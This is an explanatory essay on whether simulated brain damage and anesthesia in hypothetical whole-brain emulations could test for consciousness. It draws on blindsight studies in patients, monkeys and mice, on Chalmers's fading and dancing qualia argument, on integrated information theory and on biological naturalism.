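# Simulated brain damage and anesthesia as tests of consciousness in brain emulations

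## What it means to lesion or anesthetize a brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal mechanisms as well as its outward behavior. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If somebody did, and the emulation could see and speak through a simulated body, researchers could change the software to roughly imitate the effects of strokes and anesthetic drugs on people, then ask the emulation what had changed.

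In a hypothetical test, an emulated woman sees normally through simulated eyes until an operator switches off the primary visual cortex (V1) in her right hemisphere. V1 is the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, and the right V1 handles the left half of the visual field. A small light then comes on somewhere to her left. The operator asks her to point to it, guessing if she must, and to say whether she sees it.

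Some people with this kind of damage point correctly more often than chance would predict while denying that they see anything, a condition called blindsight. Whether the emulated woman should do the same is mostly a question about how the brain works and how accurate the copy is, and running the test would go a long way toward answering it. If she did, she might have lost visual experience she used to have on that side, or the model might only contain a good copy of whatever makes people say such things. It is much less clear that the test could show which of these is true, even with many repetitions.

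Drugs raise the same pair of questions. Suppose the operator changes the model's parameters to simulate the action of propofol, a common anesthetic, and the woman stops answering. She has lost responsiveness, which is the ability to react to commands or stimuli. But some patients who were unresponsive under propofol later report having dreamed, so loss of responsiveness does not establish loss of experience.

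### Experience, access and report

"Experience" here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone sees a light or feels pain. "Access" means the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. In people the two normally occur together, so they are easy to confuse. The reporting machinery is the set of processes that produce a system's statements, confidence ratings and other signs about its own states. In an emulation, the operator could trace that machinery neuron by neuron, from the simulated retina to the simulated vocal cords, and would find a complete causal account of why the emulated person said "no, I don't see it". The dispute is over whether experience plays any part in that account.

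A dissociation is the loss of one ability while another that normally goes with it remains. In blindsight, for example, people can still point to a stimulus that they report not seeing. That report alone doesn't establish a dissociation, because the answer to "did you see it?" depends on both the observer's sensitivity and her criterion. Some internal signal in the observer fluctuates, and a light raises it on average. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well that signal separates stimulus from no stimulus, regardless of her willingness to say "yes". Researchers estimate it from how often she says "yes" when there is a light and when there is none. The criterion is how strong the signal must be before she says "yes". An observer with a high criterion can deny seeing most of the lights while her signal still carries plenty of information about them, so a denial on its own might reflect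 caution rather than blindness.

Another measure is type 2 sensitivity, which is how well a subject's confidence separates her correct answers from her wrong ones. It is measured as the area under a curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Someone who points accurately but scores 0.5 cannot tell which of her guesses are correct.

### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not use the same internal process. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly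 in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

The diary model also has no V1. Deleting a tenth of its parameters would presumably make it write worse, but the deletion would not correspond to any injury a person could suffer. This is the main reason for wanting an emulation here rather than a good mimic. Linssen and Koene (2025) make a related point about weather forecasting in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. A statistical forecast from the last few days' temperatures and a detailed simulation of air currents may give the same prediction for tomorrow, but they expect the simulation to hold up better in conditions it wasn't fitted to. Brain damage ought to be such a condition for an emulation built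 from a healthy brain.

A whole-brain model, unlike a whole-brain emulation, is a coarse simulation that describes each brain region with a few equations. *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a recent set of these models covering 6,986 people, with 90 regions each. The researchers tuned each model until its simulated scanner signal resembled that person's own. An operator can delete a region from such a model and watch the remaining activity change, but the model can't answer questions about what it sees.

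How much detail an emulation needs is unsettled, and experience may require a different amount than behavior. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, considers whether a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, would be enough to reproduce a mind. Belief seems to be defined by its causes and effects, so a model with the right wiring might well have beliefs. This seems less true of experiencing something as green. He concludes that the answer depends on one's theory of consciousness, even among people who agree that the mind is physical.

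An emulation's level of detail also limits which tests an operator can run. A wiring map shows where V1 is and what it connects to, which may be enough to specify a lesion. But anesthetics act on receptors, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy (the source of nearly all existing synapse-level maps) records very little about which receptors are where. A model could therefore be ready for a simulated lesion well before anyone could realistically simulate a dose of propofol.

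### The test, step by step

1. Record the intact emulation. The operator saves its complete state, then measures how well the woman points, how often she says "yes" and how confident she is. Her scores should match those of the person who supplied the brain scan, good or bad. Linssen and Koene observe that the emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.
2. Intervene on the simulated tissue and on nothing else. For a simulated lesion the operator removes chosen neurons or holds them silent; for simulated anesthesia, the operator changes the parameters that stand for the drug's action. Nobody retrains the model afterwards or touches the parts that produce speech.
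3. Measure performance and report separately. Forced guesses show what information still guides her actions. Yes-or-no answers, with some trials on which no light appears, yield d′ and the criterion, and confidence ratings yield Type 2 sensitivity.
4. Compare the pattern with patients who have similar damage or who received a similar dose.
5. Restore the saved state.

Comparing a lesioned emulation with a patient is difficult because the patient's brain may have had years to reorganize before testing. An emulation tested a minute after the operator silences its primary visual cortex (V1) has had no time to reorganize. It can do so later only if the model includes the growth and pruning of connections and the operator lets it run. If the emulation and the patient perform differently, the reason could simply be that their brains are at different stages of recovery.

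Restoring the saved state after anesthesia would return the woman to a moment before the drug, with no memory of what followed. Patients who report dreams do so after waking, so the operator would have to lift the drug, let her wake normally, and ask what she remembers before restoring the saved state. After a lesion, the operator could likewise switch V1 back on while leaving her memories of the session intact, and ask about the lights she had denied seeing, which is impossible with a patient who has permanently lost V1.

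Software lets an operator reverse a lesion and control the experiment in other ways that are impossible in a clinic. Strokes follow blood vessels and tend to damage neighboring tissue, so two patients seldom have quite the same lesion. A simulated lesion can stop exactly at the border of V1 or remove just one of its layers. As a control, the operator can remove the same number of neurons from an irrelevant area. The operator can also start every trial from the same saved state, which rules out practice and fatigue. If the model's random fluctuations are also the same each time, every run will be identical, so the operator has to vary them to get any statistics. All of this assumes that the repeated runs harm nobody, which is far from obvious.

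Simulation also introduces errors that don't occur in patients. A computer updates a simulated brain in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene warn that steps that are too large make neurons fire in artificial synchrony. Synchronized activity is also a familiar sign of anesthesia, so an operator who saw it appear under a simulated drug would need to repeat the run with smaller steps before attributing the synchrony to the drug.

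### Brain emulation in late 2026

The closest thing so far to a lesion study on an emulated brain used a model of the fruit fly's brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of about 127,400 neurons from the fly's wiring map. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time and fires when it crosses a threshold. A single free parameter sets how strongly one synapse affects the next cell. They activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube (proboscis). To see which neurons the motor response depended on, they then silenced the 200 that responded most to sugar, one at a time and at eight levels of stimulation. As a control, they randomly scrambled the connection strengths 100 times, and the motor neuron fired in only one of the scrambled versions.

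Researchers tested a number of the model's predictions in living flies. The model identified six neurons whose loss should reduce feeding in response to water, and silencing five of the six reduced it in real flies. Four of the five neurons it predicted to be dispensable were dispensable in the flies. Across 164 predictions in total, 91 percent agreed with experiment. The figure falls to 84 percent without a large screen in which most cell types had no effect in either the model or the fly.

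That is a good record for so simple a model. The neuron that it wrongly marked as dispensable, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, signaling molecules that the model leaves out. The model's neurons also don't fire until something excites them, so inhibition has no activity to suppress in a resting brain. Shiu and colleagues expect poor results wherever steady inhibition or chemical modulation matters. Both matter a great deal in anesthesia, so success with simulated lesions in this fly gives little reason to trust a simulated drug. Researchers can also measure only the simulated fly's performance, by reading out a motor neuron, because the fly has no second channel through which it could deny having tasted the sugar.

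In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a fly-brain model moving a virtual fly, and its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had "uploaded" a fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly called the work a first step. Critics asked, in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, how the brain could be controlling the body when the model appeared to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. About two weeks after the announcement, another group showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also drive a virtual fly body, as The Transmitter reported in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*.

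The worm result matters for lesion tests because if training can make a model with the wrong brain walk, then lifelike walking is weak evidence that a model's brain is correct, and a lesion may reveal more about the training than about the animal. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found much the same problem in the demonstrations that followed the release of a male fly's wiring map in September. Most of those whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the fly that seemed to play a video game had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report, describes a more careful model, presented in November, that links the fly's wiring to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles. When the virtual fly turned, neurons running down from its brain showed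 activity like that of living flies, and activating those neurons made it turn.

The largest detailed model of mammalian tissue is a mouse cortex that Kuriyama and colleagues ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and presented at the SC25 conference in November 2025. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) gives its size as about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it in a resting state. An operator could already silence its primary visual cortex (V1), but a resting cortex without eyes or a body performs no task that the lesion could impair. The model also lacks the structures beneath the cortex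 that many researchers think carry some of the signals in blindsight.

The gap is wider for humans. The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimeter, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified neurons have been fully proofread. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, at 1/120th of natural speed, but Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

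Two other human projects are called "digital twins", but by the definitions above they are simulations. Either might become very good at predicting what a scanner will record, but neither has simulated neurons for an operator to silence. Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts how a brain will respond to sights and sounds (*Introducing TRIBE v2*, 2026). In its Digital Brain Project, announced on 2 November 2026, Stanford plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years (*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, The Transmitter, 2026).

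No human emulation yet exists that could report anything, whether a light or a dream. According to Asimov Press' essay, the first one is a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues, who leave consciousness out of their report, want the field to judge its models by their responses to controlled perturbations as well as by how well they predict ordinary activity. A simulated lesion is one such perturbation, so researchers may end up running the first half of this test, which concerns accuracy, for reasons unrelated to experience.

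## The case that a match is evidence of experience

Suppose the emulated woman shows blindsight after the lesion, as some patients do. Some philosophers and scientists would take this as evidence that she consciously saw the lights on her left until the lesion took that experience away. Some think an accurate enough copy of a brain must have the same experiences as the original. Others think science can track experience by its effects before anyone knows what experience is, as researchers already try to do with monkeys.

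### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the best-known argument that a copy shares its original's experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He defends a principle of organizational invariance, according to which any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. A system's functional organization consists of its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the present states of all the components. It doesn't matter what the components are made of. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons probably suffices for a brain. The two systems must also be in corresponding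 states, because the same brain has different experiences when awake and asleep.

Chalmers argues by supposing the opposite, that a robot made of silicon chips could have a man's exact functional organization but no experience. He then imagines surgeons turning the man into this robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs. The man's functional organization never changes, so his behavior doesn't either. But his experience is full at the start and absent at the end, so he must lose it along the way.

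The man could lose his experience all at once. Replacing a single neuron would then end his whole field of experience, and a surgeon could turn it on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. No known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump, and Chalmers thinks experience is very unlikely to be the exception.

The other possibility is that experience fades gradually. Halfway between the human and the robot is a man Chalmers calls Joe, who is watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences tepid pink and murky brown. He may complain about the noise when all he hears is a distant rumble. Joe is conscious and fully rational, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers objects that nothing we know of behaves this way, not that the case is contradictory. When experience fades in ordinary life,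 functioning changes with it. People falling asleep, for example, don't go on believing they are wide awake. He concludes that Joe's experience probably wouldn't fade, in which case the robot has experience too.

John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the person knows he is going blind but hears his own voice say, out of his control, that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that a new belief would require some difference in the brain's processing, and the replacement leaves that processing unchanged.

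This still allows the robot to have different experiences from the man's, such as blue where he has red. To rule that out, Chalmers divides the replacement into ten stages and adds a switch. Red and blue are so different that the experiences at some two neighboring stages, at least, must differ noticeably, though only a tenth of the brain separates those stages. Surgeons build the silicon version of that tenth and install it in the man's head as a backup. When they flip the switch, the backup takes over and the apple on his desk looks blue instead of red, until they flip it back. His functional organization stays the same throughout, so he notices nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers finds these "dancing qualia" much harder to believe in than Joe's case. He adds that if they were possible, they might be happening to everyone all the time, because the molecules in our neurons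 are constantly changing too.

### What follows for a lesion

Suppose a stroke destroys a woman's right V1, and an operator disables the same region in her emulation. If the two damaged systems still have the same functional organization, then by Chalmers's principle they have the same experiences, so the emulation has lost whatever the patient has lost. The principle does not specify what that is. If people with blindsight keep some faint experience on the blind side, then so does the emulation.

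Nobody fitted the emulation to the effects of the lesion, so a match makes it more likely that the emulation has the right organization. Given the principle, a match also makes it more likely that the emulation has the right experiences. Many matches across different lesions would be stronger evidence than one, especially if the emulation also made the patients' characteristic mistakes.

The replacement argument also works on a patient. If a man with blindsight has no visual experience on his left but his silicon counterpart does, then somewhere in the series between them is a rational man who sees lights on his left and sincerely denies it. That is about as hard to believe as Joe's case. But some people who have gone blind through brain damage insist that they can see, and critics have cited them as real cases of people who are badly mistaken about their own experience. Chalmers answers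 that these patients' reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is not. This seems right, but it means nobody can start from such a patient and argue that her emulation shares her experience. The principle would have to be established with healthy brains first and then extended to hers.

Chalmers would allow that software can have the right organization. He extends the argument to a single tiny man who does the work of every neuron in turn and keeps written records of their states, as long as the causal relations among the records match those in the brain. Integrated information theory and some biological views of consciousness deny this.

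### Would anyone notice?

The main objection is to the idea that the man with the switch in his head ought to notice a change. *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) considers a case in which the signals passing from the back of the brain to the front are exactly the same after the swap. If introspection depends on those signals, it can't detect a change, so it isn't absurd that it should miss a real one. A related worry is that a skeptic who distrusts the robot's reports about its experience has no obvious reason to trust Joe's, which come from the same functional organization.

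A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post defended Chalmers by pointing out that he claimed only that the scenario is unlikely to be true of the actual world, not that it is inconceivable. Also, if large changes in experience can escape an attentive and rational person, as the skeptic holds, then none of us has much reason to think that our own experience has been stable for the last minute. I think this second point is a good reply to someone who trusts introspection in ordinary life, but a weaker one to someone who doesn't.

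*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* instead assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious neural activity has a particular kind of holistic structure. If so, the systems in the middle of the series may be neither clearly conscious nor clearly not, so none of them would be plainly conscious and plainly mistaken, as Joe is. The dancing qualia argument might survive this objection better, since a man who is fully conscious before the switch would still drift in and out of a borderline state without noticing.

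### Consciousness as a natural kind

A match could also matter to someone who rejects Chalmers's principle. Doctors recognized AIDS in 1981 from a cluster of unusual infections and cancers, two years before anyone isolated the virus. They couldn't yet define the disease by its cause, but they reasoned that so many rare conditions would not keep occurring together unless something produced them all. Once they had the virus, they could find it in people with no symptoms.

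Nicholas Shea, in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* (2012), proposes studying experience in much the same way, as a natural kind, a category whose members resemble each other because they share an underlying nature. Researchers begin with people who can say whether they saw something. They look for other differences between the seen and unseen cases, in what people can do with the information and in how their brains respond. If these differences reliably occur together, a single property probably explains them, and researchers can look for that property where no report is available. Tim Bayne and Shea develop the idea in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* (2020). Andy Mckilliam, in *Natural Kind Reasoning in Consciousness Science* (2024), presents it as a useful alternative to testing theories of consciousness against each other when the theories disagree about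 what would count as a test.

*Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth, Massimini and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to validate a test for subjects who can't confirm the result, including infants, animals and AI systems. One approach, based on natural-kind reasoning, is to start with healthy adults and gradually extend the tests to other subjects, revising them along the way.

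For an emulation, how the signs of consciousness disappear and return is more informative than their presence. A language model can produce most of the verbal signs because people have written about them so often. It would be more surprising if simulated propofol removed a group of abilities together, and a simulated V1 lesion removed the same group for half of the visual field but left the emulation able to point to objects there. That would suggest that the abilities depend on each other in the emulation as they do in a person.

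A cluster of shared properties can cover two different kinds of thing. The usual example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike and serve the same purposes. Experience in people and its counterpart in software might also be two different things. Another problem is that the method starts from reports, so the property that best explains the cluster might be access, which experience accompanies in healthy adults but perhaps not elsewhere. Defenders can answer that researchers may later use the cluster to correct the reports, as doctors used the virus to correct the list of symptoms, but nobody has yet found the equivalent of the virus for experience.

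### Monkeys that class lights as blanks

Monkeys can't say what they see, so researchers testing them for blindsight already have to infer experience from a pattern of performance. In the classic experiment, published in 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig gave two touch-screen tasks to monkeys that had lost V1 on one side.

In the localization task, a light flashed briefly at one of four positions and the monkey earned a reward by touching the place. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) reports that the lesioned monkeys succeeded more than 90 percent of the time even on the blind side. In the second task, half the trials had no light, and on those the monkey had to touch a permanently outlined square to indicate a blank. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes how the monkeys learned this rule with lights in their good field and were then shown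 occasional lights in the blind field. They consistently responded to these lights by touching the square, as if the trials were blank, even though they could locate the same kind of light almost perfectly in the other task. Similarly, a blindsight patient points to a light and denies seeing it. *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight* (Cowey and Stoerig, 1997) followed this up by testing three monkeys on two versions of the classification task.

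Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, object that a monkey might see a light in one task and miss it in the other. The second task has a more complicated rule, and remembering it might narrow the monkey's attention so that it overlooks lights on its damaged side that it would otherwise see. Allen-Hermanson accepts that the original design can't exclude this but thinks it a poor explanation. People whose attention sticks to one object have trouble locating things by touch, and these monkeys don't. The monkeys also fail to recognize fruit or a model snake on the blind side even when they seem to be attending to it, though a snake ought to attract a monkey's attention if anything does.

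Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, fixed several of these problems. They removed the left V1 of two macaques and recorded their eye movements in two tasks. In the forced-choice task, a target always appeared at one of two positions and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, there was sometimes no target, and the monkey then had to keep its eyes still. The monkeys did both tasks in the same session with identical targets. As a control, they repeated both tasks with very faint targets on the unaffected side of the visual field.

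A monkey that picks the correct one of two positions on 90 percent of trials has presumably located the target on 80 percent of trials and guessed correctly on half of the rest. Yoshida and Isa used this reasoning to work out how many targets each monkey should have found in the yes-no task.

| Monkey and target | Forced choice correct | Yes-no hits expected | Yes-no hits observed |
|---|---|---|---|
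| T, blind side | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| A, blind side | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| T, faint target on good side | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| A, faint target on good side | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The monkeys missed far more blind-side targets than expected, but showed no such gap with faint targets on the good side. The more complicated rule applied in both cases, so it can't explain the gap alone, though it might when combined with the damage. A cautious criterion can't explain the gap either. The researchers made the monkeys more or less willing to move their eyes by varying how often a target appeared, and blind-side sensitivity was still lower in the yes-no task than in the forced-choice task.

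The match is less neat for response bias, since the monkeys leaned toward "yes" on the blind side and the well-studied patient G.Y. leaned toward "no". Yoshida and Isa suggest that G.Y. was describing his awareness while the monkeys were trying to get juice. When experimenters told G.Y. to guess whenever he was unsure, his bias disappeared. Experimenters could ask an emulated person either to report her awareness or to guess when unsure, so in this respect she would be a better subject than a monkey.

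*Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* (Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to mice. The mice ran toward targets in virtual reality, with a central target to choose when there was nothing on either side. After the researchers removed the left V1, 14 of 16 mice acted blind on the right, running to the center even when the reward was on the right. Without a central target, 8 of those 14 did use the right-hand target. Dimming the right-hand target for intact mice did not produce the same pattern.

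The mouse results also complicate the simulated lesion. Removing V1 causes degeneration in part of the thalamus that feeds it, and the mice acted blind only when both were damaged. When the researchers destroyed V1 with a method that spared the thalamus, the mice could still see after time to recover. If people are similar, an operator who silences only V1 may fail to reproduce lasting blindsight even in an accurate emulation. Bhatla and colleagues call the vision their mice lost "putatively" conscious because they have no direct access to a mouse's experience.

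### Masking and the facilitation hypothesis

Researchers can also compare seen and unseen stimuli in a healthy brain. Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys*, used a task in which the two have opposite effects. A cue appears on one side of a screen and predicts a target on the other. People who see the cue learn to look away from it, so they respond faster to the target. If the cue is too brief to see, it draws their attention to the wrong side and they respond more slowly. Monkeys showed the same reversal. This is better evidence than a simple drop in performance, because a weaker version of the same process should shrink the effect rather than reverse it. However, a brief cue may be too weak to trigger the learned rule for reasons unrelated to experience.

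Jonathan Birch, in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022), turns this kind of result into a general research program. His facilitation hypothesis is that conscious perception of a stimulus, compared with unconscious perception of it, facilitates a cluster of cognitive abilities in relation to that stimulus. His candidates include:

- trace conditioning, which means learning that one event predicts another after a gap in time;
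- rapid reversal learning, in which an animal quickly adjusts when the rewarded and unrewarded options swap;
- cross-modal learning, in which it connects information from different senses.

Birch proposes first testing whether an animal such as a bee has these abilities and whether they occur together. Experimenters would then mask the stimulus by showing something else immediately before or after it, which in people can prevent awareness while leaving some processing intact. If masking disabled all of these abilities but spared simpler kinds of learning, that would be evidence that the bee normally perceives the stimulus consciously. Birch calls the approach "theory-light" because it assumes that consciousness affects cognition but doesn't assume a particular account of what consciousness is.

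An emulation could take the same tests, and a simulated V1 lesion would give the operator a second way to make a stimulus unseen. If masking and the lesion both removed the same abilities, the case for a common cause would be stronger. The hypothesis needs careful testing, though, because some learning survives the loss of V1. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, monkeys learned where to find a hidden target area from cues on their blind side. But they kept searching after a cue on that side and stopped after one on the good side, as if the blind-side cue left them less sure that they had found the place. A test of only whether the monkeys could learn would not have shown this difference.

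### From a related animal to software

People and macaques inherited similar visual systems from a common ancestor. When the same damage produces the same odd pattern in both, the causes are unlikely to be completely different. The monkey experiments can therefore provide some evidence about experience, even though monkeys can't give a verbal report. As it stands, this argument doesn't extend to emulations, because they have no ancestors.

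A defender can reply that ancestry matters only because it makes similar mechanisms likely, and that an emulation's mechanisms are copied directly from a human brain. Its wiring would be closer to the patient's than a macaque's is. But a macaque also has living cells, cell chemistry and a body to keep alive, as we do, while an emulation represents these only as numbers, if at all. Since monkeys share both these features and similar wiring with us, the animal evidence can't show which of them experience depends on. A defender who extends the inference to software therefore needs another reason to think that organization is enough, such as Chalmers's argument.

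Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the right organization is enough for experience, and assumes that an emulation without that organization would have none. Before the test, she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the emulation has the right organization, so her probability that it has experience is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If a good match under several lesions raises the 0.4 to 0.9, her probability of experience more than doubles, to 0.45. More matches could bring it close to 0.5 but no higher, because an emulation with the right organization would behave the same way whether or not organization was enough for experience.

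## The case that a match shows only copied reporting machinery

Skeptics about the test start from this limit on what a match can show, and argue as follows:

1. A patient's pointing, her yes-or-no answers and her confidence ratings are all effects of physical processes in her brain.
2. A faithful emulation copies those processes, and a simulated lesion changes the copy as the real lesion changes the brain.
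3. A faithful emulation will therefore show the same dissociations as the patient, whether or not it has experience.
4. A result that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false is no evidence for the claim.
5. So if an emulation is already known to be faithful, its match with the patient is no evidence that it has experience.

When nobody is sure that the emulation is faithful, a match can still raise the probability of experience indirectly, as in the example with invented numbers. The size of the rise depends on how likely it is that the right organization is enough for experience. A skeptic who puts this at 0.05 instead of 0.5 would raise her probability of experience from 0.02 to 0.045 after the same run of matches, and no number of further matches could take it above 0.05.

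A dualist might reject the first premise. If experience is something non-physical that changes what neurons do, a copy of the physical processes alone should at some point behave differently from the original, perhaps when the operator asks the emulated woman what she sees. A perfect match would then be a serious problem for anyone who thought she had no experience. But few scientists expect to find neurons doing things that their physical inputs can't explain.

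The argument allows that experience may have a function in people. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, suggests that experience might be like the water in a hydraulic computer. The machine stops without its water, but an electrical computer can do the same calculations without any. Experience might likewise serve a function in a brain that something else serves in an emulation.

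All this shows only that the test could miss an absence of experience. To argue that experience is absent, skeptics need a theory of what experience depends on.

### Integrated information theory and the computer

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, identifies experience with a physical system's causal structure. The units of a brain, perhaps its neurons, affect what other units do next. A number called φ (phi) measures how much of this causal power belongs to the system as a whole and would disappear if the system were split into independent parts. A group of units is conscious only if its φ is above zero and higher than that of any other group that shares units with it. Such a group is called a complex.

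To calculate φ, a researcher needs a table that lists every state the system could be in, with the probability of each possible next state. The table includes states that the system may never enter, so φ depends on what the units could do as well as what they are doing.

Integrated information theory requires its units to be physical. When a neuron fires, it changes the voltage of the cells it connects to. A simulated neuron is a set of numbers in a computer's memory, and they change only because the processor reads them, calculates new ones and writes them back. Tononi and Christof Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The computer itself is physical, so the theory applies to its circuits instead. Tononi and Koch suspected that these would split into many tiny complexes with low φ, because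 each element of a digital circuit connects to only a few others.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through the calculation for pairs of systems small enough to analyze, made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other and is functionally equivalent to it. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an earlier paper on IIT, describes such a pair, in which a computer of 117 gates simulates four logic gates. The four gates form an integrated system, but the computer as a whole has a φ of zero.

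A stored-program computer's memory holds the rules of whatever it simulates, so loading a different program changes the simulation but not the gates and wires. This helps explain why Findlay and colleagues found that their result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does. They conclude that, if IIT is correct, a digital computer could simulate a person's behavior without the person's experience, possibly even by simulating her neurons. Their computer had 117 gates, far fewer than a machine would need to run a human brain, but *Only what exists can cause* maintains that size makes no difference.

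Under integrated information theory (IIT), copying a system's internal activity doesn't guarantee copying its experience either. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three networks of three binary units each. The networks respond to inputs in the same way and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. But their units are connected differently, so the networks have different causal structures and, according to the theory, are not equivalent in experience.

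On IIT, a simulated lesion is also very different from a stroke. A stroke in V1 destroys physical units and their connections. An operator who silences the simulated V1 changes the numbers the computer stores but leaves all its transistors and wires in place. If the computer's circuits had scattered traces of experience before the lesion, they would probably have much the same traces afterward, even though the woman had stopped saying that she saw lights on her left.

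IIT allows for conscious machines. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person if its physical causal structure closely resembled that of a natural brain. This might require a separate physical component for every neuron. An operator could run one emulation on ordinary servers and another on brain-like hardware, give both the same lesion, and get the same answers from both. A supporter of IIT would conclude that only the emulation on the brain-like hardware had lost any visual experience.

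### Living tissue

Other skeptics think that experience depends on biology. John Searle held that brains produce consciousness through their particular biological powers, and pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A common reply, made in a comment on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, is that a simulated calculator really does add numbers. Whether an emulation has experience therefore depends on whether experience is more like rain or addition, which neither example settles.

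The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a more developed case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He doubts that computation is sufficient for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. A neuron in V1 has to keep itself alive while it processes signals from the eyes, but a simulation of its metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

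Seth thinks conscious machines are unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. An emulation would be about as brain-like as software can get but would not be alive, so it's not obvious how much of his skepticism applies to it. Johannes Kleiner argues in a commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, an engineer might be able to give them to a machine.

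Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism. One holds that consciousness requires some type or degree of functional sophistication that computers can't achieve, perhaps because they have no metabolism. If so, an emulation should eventually fail to behave like the person, and a long series of matches under different lesions would count against this view. The skeptical argument needs the stronger claim that a computer could do everything the brain does and still have no experience because it isn't alive. Lesion tests could not provide evidence for or against that claim.

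### Superblindsight

Block imagines a case that helps show what an emulation without experience would be like. Ordinary blindsight patients can guess correctly only when an experimenter gives them a few options, such as an X or an O. They don't use the information spontaneously, so a thirsty patient won't reach for a glass of water on his blind side. Block imagines training a patient to prompt himself, so that he just knows there is an X on his blind side, as some people just know what time it is. He can mention the X and reason about it, but he says he doesn't see it, whereas he does see an X on his good side.

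Block calls this superblindsight. If the man is right about himself, his visual system gives him access to the X without any visual experience of it. Block doesn't claim that anyone has the condition, and he finds its apparent absence in real patients striking. He mentions a monkey called Helen who got around fairly well after losing nearly all of her visual cortex, but what remained may have let her see consciously.

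A faithful emulation without experience would have something like superblindsight across its whole visual field, and the equivalent in hearing, touch and pain. Unlike Block's patient, the emulated woman would insist that she saw the X, because the emulation copies the brain of someone who sees normally and says so.

| Subject | Access to an object on the left | Visual experience of it, by assumption | Report |
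|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight patient | Very little, only forced guesses | None | Doesn't see it |
| Superblindsight patient | Full | None | Knows it's there but doesn't see it |
| Emulation without experience, before the lesion | Full | None | Sees it |
| Emulation without experience, after the lesion | Very little, only forced guesses | None | Doesn't see it |

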